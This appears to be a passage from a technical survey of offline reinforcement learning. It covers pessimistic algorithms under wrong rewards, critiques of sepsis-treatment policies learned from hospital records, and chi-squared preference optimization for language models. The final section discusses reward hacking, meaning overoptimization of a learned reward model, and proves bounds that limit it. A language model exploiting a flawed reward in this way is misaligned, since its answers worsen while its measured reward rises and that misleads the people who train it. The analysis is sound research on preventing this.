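Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ its return under the recorded reward $\tilde r$, which may be wrong. Define a cost $c(s,a)$ that is 1 if the data distribution gives the pair $(s,a)$ zero probability, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

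$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0,$$

although nothing in its code mentions a constraint. The policy earns as much recorded reward as it can without ever leaving the data.

The proof uses the fact that a log contains no information about the rewards of state-action pairs it does not record. A pessimistic algorithm therefore has to do well under every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the recorded pairs and takes any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. One of these functions is $\tilde r - \lambda c$, which subtracts $\lambda$ each time the policy chooses an unrecorded pair. If $\lambda$ is large enough, only a policy that almost never chooses such pairs can do well. The paper proves this property for nine algorithms with finitely many states, among them ATAC, PSPI and the methods of Rashidinejad and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues.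 It has no such proof for IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good ones. Li and colleagues define positive data bias to express this. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\pi^\dagger$ the solution of the constrained problem. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of recorded rewards if, for every $\tilde r$ in the set and every $\delta \ge 0$,

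$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\delta) \quad \text{whenever} \quad J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \ge J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger) - \delta \;\text{ and }\; J_c(\pi) \le \delta.$$

In words, any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem must also be nearly optimal for the true reward. This can happen for several reasons:

- The recorded reward ranks the policies within the data in the same order as the true reward.
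- The data come from an optimal policy, so that following it is the only way to stay within them. An expert who occasionally makes bad choices breaks this condition, because the bad choices are then in the data too.
- Whoever collected the data stopped each episode before it went badly wrong, which produces a length bias.

Theorem 1, in its formal version, makes assumptions about both the data and the algorithm. The data must cover the best policy, with a finite density ratio. The recorded rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and the data must be positively biased for them. The solution $\pi^\dagger$ must also have a finite density ratio, and the extra recorded return $\kappa(\delta)$ that a policy could gain by breaking the constraint by $\delta$ must vanish as $\delta$ does. Finally, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough to allow for $R = K/\delta + 2$, where $K$ is an upper bound on $\kappa$.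 With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\iota), \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\big(\hat\pi \text{ has left the data's states by step } t\big) \le \iota,$$

where $\iota$ is $\delta + \kappa(\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. In the clinic, where $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa$ can be as large as 20. For $\delta = 0.5$ the algorithm might then have to allow for a loss of 42 at a single visit, although no recorded reward is below −1.

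The definition of positive bias already assumes much of this theorem's conclusion, namely that near-solutions of the constrained problem are good. The proof then shows that a pessimistic algorithm finds one. To measure a dataset's bias, Li and colleagues compare an algorithm's lowest score across the three wrong rewards with an estimate of the best possible score. This measure requires a simulator, and it is not independent evidence for the explanation because it is computed from the results being explained. The link between episode length and return is better evidence because anyone can check it in the data before training.

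### Where wrong rewards do harm

If the explanation is right, wrong rewards should fail where long episodes are no better than short ones. The half-cheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps. On its medium data, ATAC with wrong rewards scored about the same as cloning. On medium-expert data it scored well below cloning, and with negated rewards it got 41.0, close to the 40.7 of the medium behavior policy. A policy can stay within either the medium or the expert half of this data indefinitely, so which half it stays in depends on the reward, and negating the reward leads it to the worse half. On pure expert data, where every way of staying within the data is good, wrong rewards barely lowered the score.

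The medium-replay data are a mixture, so they offer many ways to stay upright. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on hopper using these data, compared with 84.8 using the medium data. With negated rewards, it scored 48.1, compared with 91.5. More varied data let a learner benefit more from a correct reward, but a wrong reward can also do more damage. PSPI's policy, trained on the medium-replay data with negated rewards, stayed upright for all 1,000 steps of every episode and scored 31.0, the score for standing still. It seems to have solved the constrained problem almost perfectly, by never falling and avoiding the penalty for moving forward.

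Researchers can also choose how episodes end. Li and colleagues generated data for 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Each dataset had 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. They ended an episode on success and treated success as a state that lasts forever, while failed episodes timed out after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded in 58% of tests, ATAC with the true reward in 82%, and ATAC with wrong rewards in 83% to 92%. On the drawer-opening task, cloning succeeded in 88% of tests, ATAC with the true reward in 72%, and ATAC with all rewards set to zero in 35%. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias.

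The paper also describes offline reinforcement learning as "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost, and ran ATAC on the rest. Its policies stayed within the cost limit on nine of the tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized algorithm for each task, which trained on all the data. But on four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The theorem guarantees safety only for an algorithm that stays within the data, which is not assured with neural networks.

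### Wrong rewards as a control experiment

Researchers who learn reward functions from people's preferences had run into the same problem. They usually judge a learned reward by the policy it produces, which is misleading if any reward would produce a good policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with AWR, a close relative of AWAC. On the hopper's medium-replay data, AWR's return was 1,046 when trained with the true reward, 955 when every reward was zero, and 1,127 when every reward was the dataset's average.

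Shin and colleagues show that AWR with zero rewards is behavior cloning, so this result means AWR gained little from the rewards. ATAC's scores are harder to attribute to imitation, because with zero rewards it scored more than twice as high as behavior cloning on the same data. Some of the AWR results also reflect a weak learner. With the true reward, AWR's return on the half-cheetah expert data was 468, compared with 4,096 on the medium data.

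The reward did matter in a maze task where the data came from a ball rolling between random goals. AWR's return fell from 135 with the true reward to 31 with a constant reward and 35 with zero reward. A policy can't learn which goal to reach just by staying within such data.

Later work has treated the effect mainly as a flaw in the benchmarks. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) considered D4RL unsuitable for testing learned rewards and built new datasets from Meta-World and a second simulator. Existing preference methods failed on many of the new tasks, even with a lot of feedback. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes two control runs of IQL for every task, one with the true reward and one with all rewards set to zero. On most of its tasks, learned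 rewards score between these two controls. Where the controls score about the same, the task is a poor test of a learned reward.

### Two kinds of error

Collecting more data reduces estimation error but does not correct a wrong reward. Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as a way to compete with any policy that the data cover well. If the recorded reward is wrong, those well-covered policies include any that exploit the mistake.

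Suppose the clinic's reward measures only blood pressure, while the double dose also makes patients faint. The recorded reward averages 0.5 for the standard dose and 0.8 for the double dose, but the double dose is worth only 0.3 once fainting counts. The doctors give the double dose to 10% of patients, so the true average is 0.48. If the log has 10,000 records of each dose, both SPIBB and the lower-bound rule treat the estimates as reliable and give everyone the double dose, which lowers the true average to 0.3. A KL penalty with $\alpha = 1$ raises the double dose's share only to 13%, however many records there are, and the true average falls only to 0.474.

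An anchor that loosens as evidence accumulates therefore protects against bad estimates but not against a bad reward. An anchor of fixed strength limits the damage from both, but it also limits the benefit when the reward is right. The same penalty would hold the double dose to 13% even if its true value were 0.8.

Protection like the hopper's comes from the data, which can also be biased the wrong way. Suppose the clinic discharges patients once their blood pressure is under control, and their records stop there. Unless someone marks discharge as a lasting good outcome, as Li and colleagues did for success in Meta-World, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm treats it as the worst possible outcome. It would then favor treatments that keep patients coming back, even if every recorded reward were correct.

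Li and colleagues warn that unfavorable bias in the data can keep a policy from learning good behavior even when the reward is correct, although their experiments concentrate on favorable bias. They add that relabeling the rewards may not remove social prejudice from a dataset. For example, if the doctors in a dataset never prescribed a drug to women, a sufficiently pessimistic policy would not prescribe it to women either, however the rewards were changed.

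## Sepsis treatment: improving on clinicians from hospital records

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become the usual test case for offline reinforcement learning on hospital records. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give, so the records contain many different doses for similar patients.

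### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

Komorowski and colleagues summarized each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 states. The two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, each had five dose levels (zero and four quartiles of the doses doctors gave), which makes 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end and was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers then counted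 transitions between states to estimate a decision process and computed the best policy for it.

The researchers added one safeguard, which limited the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. They discarded transitions recorded fewer than five times. The training data average about 260 decisions per state, so five records are about 2% of a typical state's decisions. The AI Clinician never takes the excluded actions, whereas SPIBB takes rare actions as often as the baseline does. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reported that doctors had chosen the advised treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, the policy gives every patient a treatment that doctors chose at most 5% of the time.

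On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The policy's estimated value in those hospitals was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

An estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe. Even without discounting, it would mean that about 8% of patients die, half the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. If stays in the test hospitals lasted about 14 steps, as in Boston, discounting reduces the value of survival to about 87, and the estimate implies a mortality below 2%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to find new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

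### Valuing a policy that nobody has followed

The estimate came from weighted importance sampling, which averages the recorded returns $G_i$ using each patient's importance weight $w_i$:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Dividing by the total weight introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many patients the estimate is effectively based on. It equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

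Suppose 100 patients each visit the clinic twice, and at each visit the doctors give a double dose with probability 0.2 and a standard dose otherwise. A new policy would give the double dose with probability 0.9. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the doctors' is 4.5 for a double dose and 0.125 for a standard dose.

| Double doses received | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
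|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 20.25 | 81% |
| One | 32 | 0.5625 | 18% |
| None | 64 | 0.0156 | 1% |

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 1,650, so the effective sample size is $100^2/1650 \approx 6$. If three quarters of the patients in the last two rows recover, the new policy's estimated recovery rate is 95% when all four patients in the first row recover and 75% when only three do.

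A policy that gives the double dose with probability 0.4 has an effective sample size of 64. If a policy's chi-squared divergence from the doctors is the same at each of $T$ visits, its effective sample size is roughly $n/(1+\chi^2)^T$ for $n$ patients. The divergence is 3.06 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second. Over 13 visits, the second policy's effective sample size would be only 5 or 6 for 100 patients. An anchor therefore helps with evaluation as well as training, but the effective sample size still falls quickly as the number of visits grows.

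Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's five authors, measured the problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They used sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, also with 750 states. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the learned policy advised. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

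To evaluate the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues softened its policy, assuming that it takes the advised action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the alternatives, so that every patient keeps some weight. But with 24 alternatives, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 if the doctors choose both actions equally often. They also built 500 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, an approach based on Thomas and colleagues' work. Choosing the best of 500 bounds favors models that scored well by chance, so the test on other hospitals is essential.

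### Critics and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same thing with one of their estimators and traced it to selection, because the only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those who went untreated, and they were less sick to begin with.

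Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that it applies to theirs. They argue that if the bias were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This answers only one version of the objection, because the estimate still depends mainly on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy at almost every step, and those patients may be unusual in other ways.

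Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, their version advised no treatment during hours when blood pressure was below the recommended target. They blamed the reward, which depended only on survival, and the coarse time steps. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four-hour step, the data for that step may show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a single case from a different model trained on different patients. They defended the reward by citing trials in which improving short-term measures such as blood pressure led to worse survival.

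The single case is weak evidence against the original policy, but Gottesman and colleagues report a broader pattern. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm assigned a higher value to minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

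As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the advised doses. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this relationship for their own learned policy, for random treatment and for no treatment. The three curves were similarly U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly advises small doses appears to do well whether or not its advice is good.

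Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients from their estimated process and got a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, so the match is little evidence of what would happen under other treatments. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

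### What a constraint changes

Later studies tested the methods from earlier sections on intensive-care records. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared DeepVent, a CQL-based policy for setting ventilators, with double deep Q-learning, which has no anchor to the data. Double deep Q-learning overestimated values, which in this problem means estimates above 1, and did so more severely for patients unlike those in the training data. DeepVent's average estimate stayed below 1 both for these patients and for those similar to the training data. For the unfamiliar patients, most of the breath volumes it recommended were between 5 and 7.5 ml per kilogram, a range the paper classifies as safe based on clinical studies.

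*Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also used MIMIC-III, found a similar advantage for BCQ in dosing heparin, a blood thinner. BCQ's estimated returns were higher and less variable than those of three unconstrained versions of deep Q-learning. These comparisons support the account of extrapolation error, but they cannot show that patients would do better, because the returns are importance-sampling estimates.

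Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared the estimated values of BCQ policies with their effective sample sizes, using 18,377 intensive-care stays. The reward for survival was 100, and the doctors' value was 94.09. Across many settings of BCQ, policies with a small effective sample size had estimated values near 100, and the values fell as the effective sample size rose. A researcher who picked the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to pick one whose estimate was based on very little data.

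Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy. The policy they chose with four-hour steps scored 94.92 on about 2,760 test patients, with an effective sample size of 162 and a 95% confidence interval from 92.5 to 96.7. The interval includes the doctors' value, so the data do not show that the policy improved on their care. The policies' choices also differed substantially from the doctors', because BCQ's constraint only filters out rare actions.

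By 2026, anchored training was common enough in this field that experiments on other questions could use it as a fixed training method. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains every policy with CQL at $\alpha = 0.5$ so that only the reward differs. It also includes a random policy as a check, which would expose the problem Gottesman and colleagues found with the U-shaped curves.

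### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In septic shock, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence from trials on when to add it. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), is limited to this narrower question. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a learner to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined hospital survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. They tested the learned rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

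In the outside hospitals, the rule departed a long way from practice:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |

Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and doctors gave it, the two chose the same hour in only 14% of cases.

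After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule also did better under weighted importance sampling in the combined data, but in the 628 patients from the original hospitals the interval for the difference included zero (−48 to 129).

The association with mortality depended on modeling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

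An unrecorded cause could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to do so, it would have to be associated with both matching treatment and mortality by a factor of at least 1.46. The same formula applied to the upper end of the confidence interval shows that a factor of about 1.27 would make the data compatible with no benefit. The records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

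Restricting the available actions can also skew a learner's recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues gave a learner control over intubation alone, it recommended intubation much more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once the learner could also choose fluids and vasopressors, because intubation was no longer the only available treatment for patients who needed more care. The OVISS learner also controlled a single treatment, so part of the jump from 31% to 87% may have the same cause.

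*ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 framework for clinicians who read AI studies, advises caution because the benefit is larger than trials would suggest. In randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the pooled relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The framework adds that subgroup analyses do not rule out a benefit from better timing. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, interprets the link between timing and survival differently, arguing that patients who start vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses die more often because they are sicker by then.

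Nobody had tested the OVISS rule prospectively when the study appeared, and the researchers called for randomized trials before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to try the model in real clinical settings. A related trial is under way at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. The trial compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min with waiting until 0.4, so it tests two fixed thresholds instead of the learned rule. In May 2026, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still described the best timing as uncertain.

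### What the doctors knew

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. This supports strongly regularizing the learned policy toward the doctors' policy, but in a hospital the doctors' policy must itself be estimated. Sun and Tang estimate it at each moment from the most similar moments in the data. At their setting, each estimate from a dataset of 100,000 recorded decisions averages about 1,600 of them, made by many different doctors.

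The averaged policy may not match how any doctor practices. Suppose that over two steps, half the doctors give fluids both times and the other half give vasopressors both times. The averaged policy gives each treatment with probability one half at each step. If the recorded state leaves out the earlier treatment, a policy that copies this average switches half the patients from one treatment to the other, which none of the doctors did.

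Missing patient information does more damage. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look gravely ill in a way that nobody writes down. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the gravely ill and from 10% to 8% in the others. The doctors can see the difference and give the drug to 90% of the gravely ill and 10% of the others.

| | Gravely ill | Others | Deaths | Mortality |
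|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 450 | 50 | 184 | 36.8% |
| Did not receive it | 50 | 450 | 70 | 14% |

The drug helps both groups, but hidden confounding makes it seem to more than double mortality in the log. Each choice has 500 records, so the effective sample size is adequate and neither choice falls below a threshold for rare actions. SPIBB would withhold the drug from everyone, and 300 patients would die, compared with 254 under the doctors' care.

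Penalizing departures from recorded behavior would limit the damage, but even an infinitely strong penalty would not restore the doctors' results. In the log, the doctors give the drug to half the patients in this state, so a cloned policy gives it to a random half, and 270 patients die. The safe-improvement guarantees, including Simão and colleagues' guarantee for an estimated baseline, do not cover this case because they assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. More records of the same kind would not help. Researchers would have to record what the doctors saw, or assign treatments at random so that the patient's appearance no longer influences who receives the drug.

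## Chi-squared preference optimization: the same problem in language models

Developers often tune a language model on a fixed set of human judgments, and the model can drift towards answers unlike any that people judged. To limit this drift, they usually add a KL penalty that keeps the model near a reference model, as in BRAC. In 2024, Huang and colleagues argued that this penalty is too weak. They proposed chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of a popular method and has a guarantee that a KL penalty alone cannot provide.

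### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Here the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a complete answer $a$. Each prompt involves a single decision, so there are no Bellman backups. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has usually already learned to imitate good answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a reward $r(x,a)$ and people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward of $a$ is higher by 1, people choose it 73% of the time.

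In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to these choices, then train the policy to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If nobody judges new answers during policy training, the problem is offline. Extrapolation error then affects the reward model instead of a critic. The estimated reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is usually called overoptimization or reward hacking.

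Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. Under the KL-regularized optimum, an answer's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the preferred answers $a_+$ and rejected answers $a_-$ by minimizing

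$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\Big).$$

### What each distance limits

Suppose the reference policy gives a common answer with probability 0.999 and a rare one with probability 0.001, while the tuned policy gives the same answers with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence is about 5.9 and the chi-squared divergence about 809. If the rare answer's reference probability were one in a million, KL would only double, to about 12.1, but chi-squared would grow a thousandfold.

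This matters for how much harm a policy can do. Let $\text{cost}(a) \ge 0$ be any kind of harm, including kinds that no reward model measures. If no answer is more than $c$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\text{cost}(a) \;\le\; \sum_a c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\text{cost}(a) = c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}].$$

Quantilization relies on this bound. A quantilizer might pick at random from the best tenth of the reference's answers, ranked by estimated reward, so $c = 10$. The cap must apply to whole answers, because a cap of 1.1 on each of 100 words would allow a ratio of almost 14,000 for the whole answer.

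A limit on the chi-squared divergence gives a weaker bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\text{cost}\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\Big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}^2]} = \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}^2]}.$$

The reference's average squared cost must therefore be small, which is more demanding than a small average cost.

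KL requires more still. Treating the cost as the reward in BRAC's KL-regularized problem gives, for every $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t\cdot\text{cost}}\big]\Big).$$

This is useful only if the exponential average is finite for some $t$, so large costs must become exponentially rare under the reference.

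The table compares the three limits when a single answer causes all the harm. Each entry is the highest expected harm a policy can cause, as a multiple of the reference policy's. A ratio cap of 2 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, which implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69.

| Reference's probability of the harmful answer | KL at most 0.69 | Chi-squared at most 1 | Ratio at most 2 |
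|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 165 | 33 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 68,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 42 million | 32,000 | 2 |

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward's errors have heavier than exponential tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no more useful than the reference. The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so this may not yet be a problem in practice.

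### One extra term in the loss

χPO replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the density ratio. It also clips the difference between the two answers' terms to a fixed range. The new loss corresponds to a penalty of $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2 + \mathrm{KL})$, which resembles the chi-squared penalty implicit in CQL. The KL part is there for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula that turns policies into rewards then fails.

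Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and one answer keeps its reference probability while a second has an estimated reward 1 higher. DPO makes the second answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference. χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely, because the ratio $z$ of its new probability to its reference probability solves $z + \log z = 11$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the largest ratio is about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ for χPO but can reach about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ for DPO.

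### The guarantee and its proof

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a comparison policy $\pi^*$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\Pi$ is the family of policies and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences that policies in $\Pi$ imply. The coverage term $C^*$ is the average density ratio of $\pi^*$, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence. As with ATAC, the data need to cover only the comparison policy. For the reference itself, $C^* = 1$, so χPO should never do much worse than the model it started from.

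The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one answer is far better than another, it wins almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about the size of the gap. The factor is 7.4 for $R_{\max} = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R_{\max} = 5$. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a dataset that covers only one good policy is no longer enough, however large it is.

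The proof applies the chi-squared bound on harm, with the reward model's error as the cost. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on pairs of answers from the reference. The policy's estimated advantage over the reference can then be too high by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. Subtracting the penalty leaves

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2} - \tfrac12\beta\chi^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

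however far the policy moves. The penalty grows faster than the error it has to offset. A KL penalty can grow far more slowly than that error.

### Why no setting of the KL penalty works

To show that tuning cannot fix this, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally common prompts. For each prompt, the reference gives its usual answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a fourth answer otherwise.

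- For the first prompt, the usual answer is slightly better than the rest, which are worth 0. Its advantage is $\log 2/(2\log n)$, or about 0.04 for 10,000 comparisons.
- For the second, the usual answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the others are worth 0.

With probability about 13%, none of the comparisons includes a rare answer. The learner then has no data showing which rare answer is good, and may pick the wrong one. It could still do well by always giving the usual answer, but this requires a small $\beta$ for the first prompt, where the usual answer's advantage is tiny, and a large $\beta$ for the second, to avoid switching to the overrated rare answer. The penalty for moving all probability to the rare answer is only $\beta\log(2n)$ under KL, compared with about $\beta n$ under the chi-squared part of χPO's penalty.

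The table shows how far the learned policy falls short of always giving the usual answer, averaged over the two prompts, when the learner has picked the wrong rare answer. It uses the best $\beta$ for KL and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ for χPO.

| Comparisons | KL | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

In problems of this kind, the shortfall under KL can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it can require squaring $n$. With χPO, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The construction is contrived, and the difference between the two methods is modest at 100 comparisons.

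Adding a cloning term to the DPO loss, a remedy others had proposed, does not help here. The policies for the two possible rewards give the recorded answers the same probabilities, so the cloning term has the same value for both.

The second prompt also reproduces a known oddity of DPO, which sometimes lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. With 100 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO lowers the probability of the usual answer from 50% to 40% and gives 60% to a rare answer that appears in none of the comparisons. χPO raises the probability of the usual answer to 93%.

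### The 2024 experiment and a later test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was already small at the time. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
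| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
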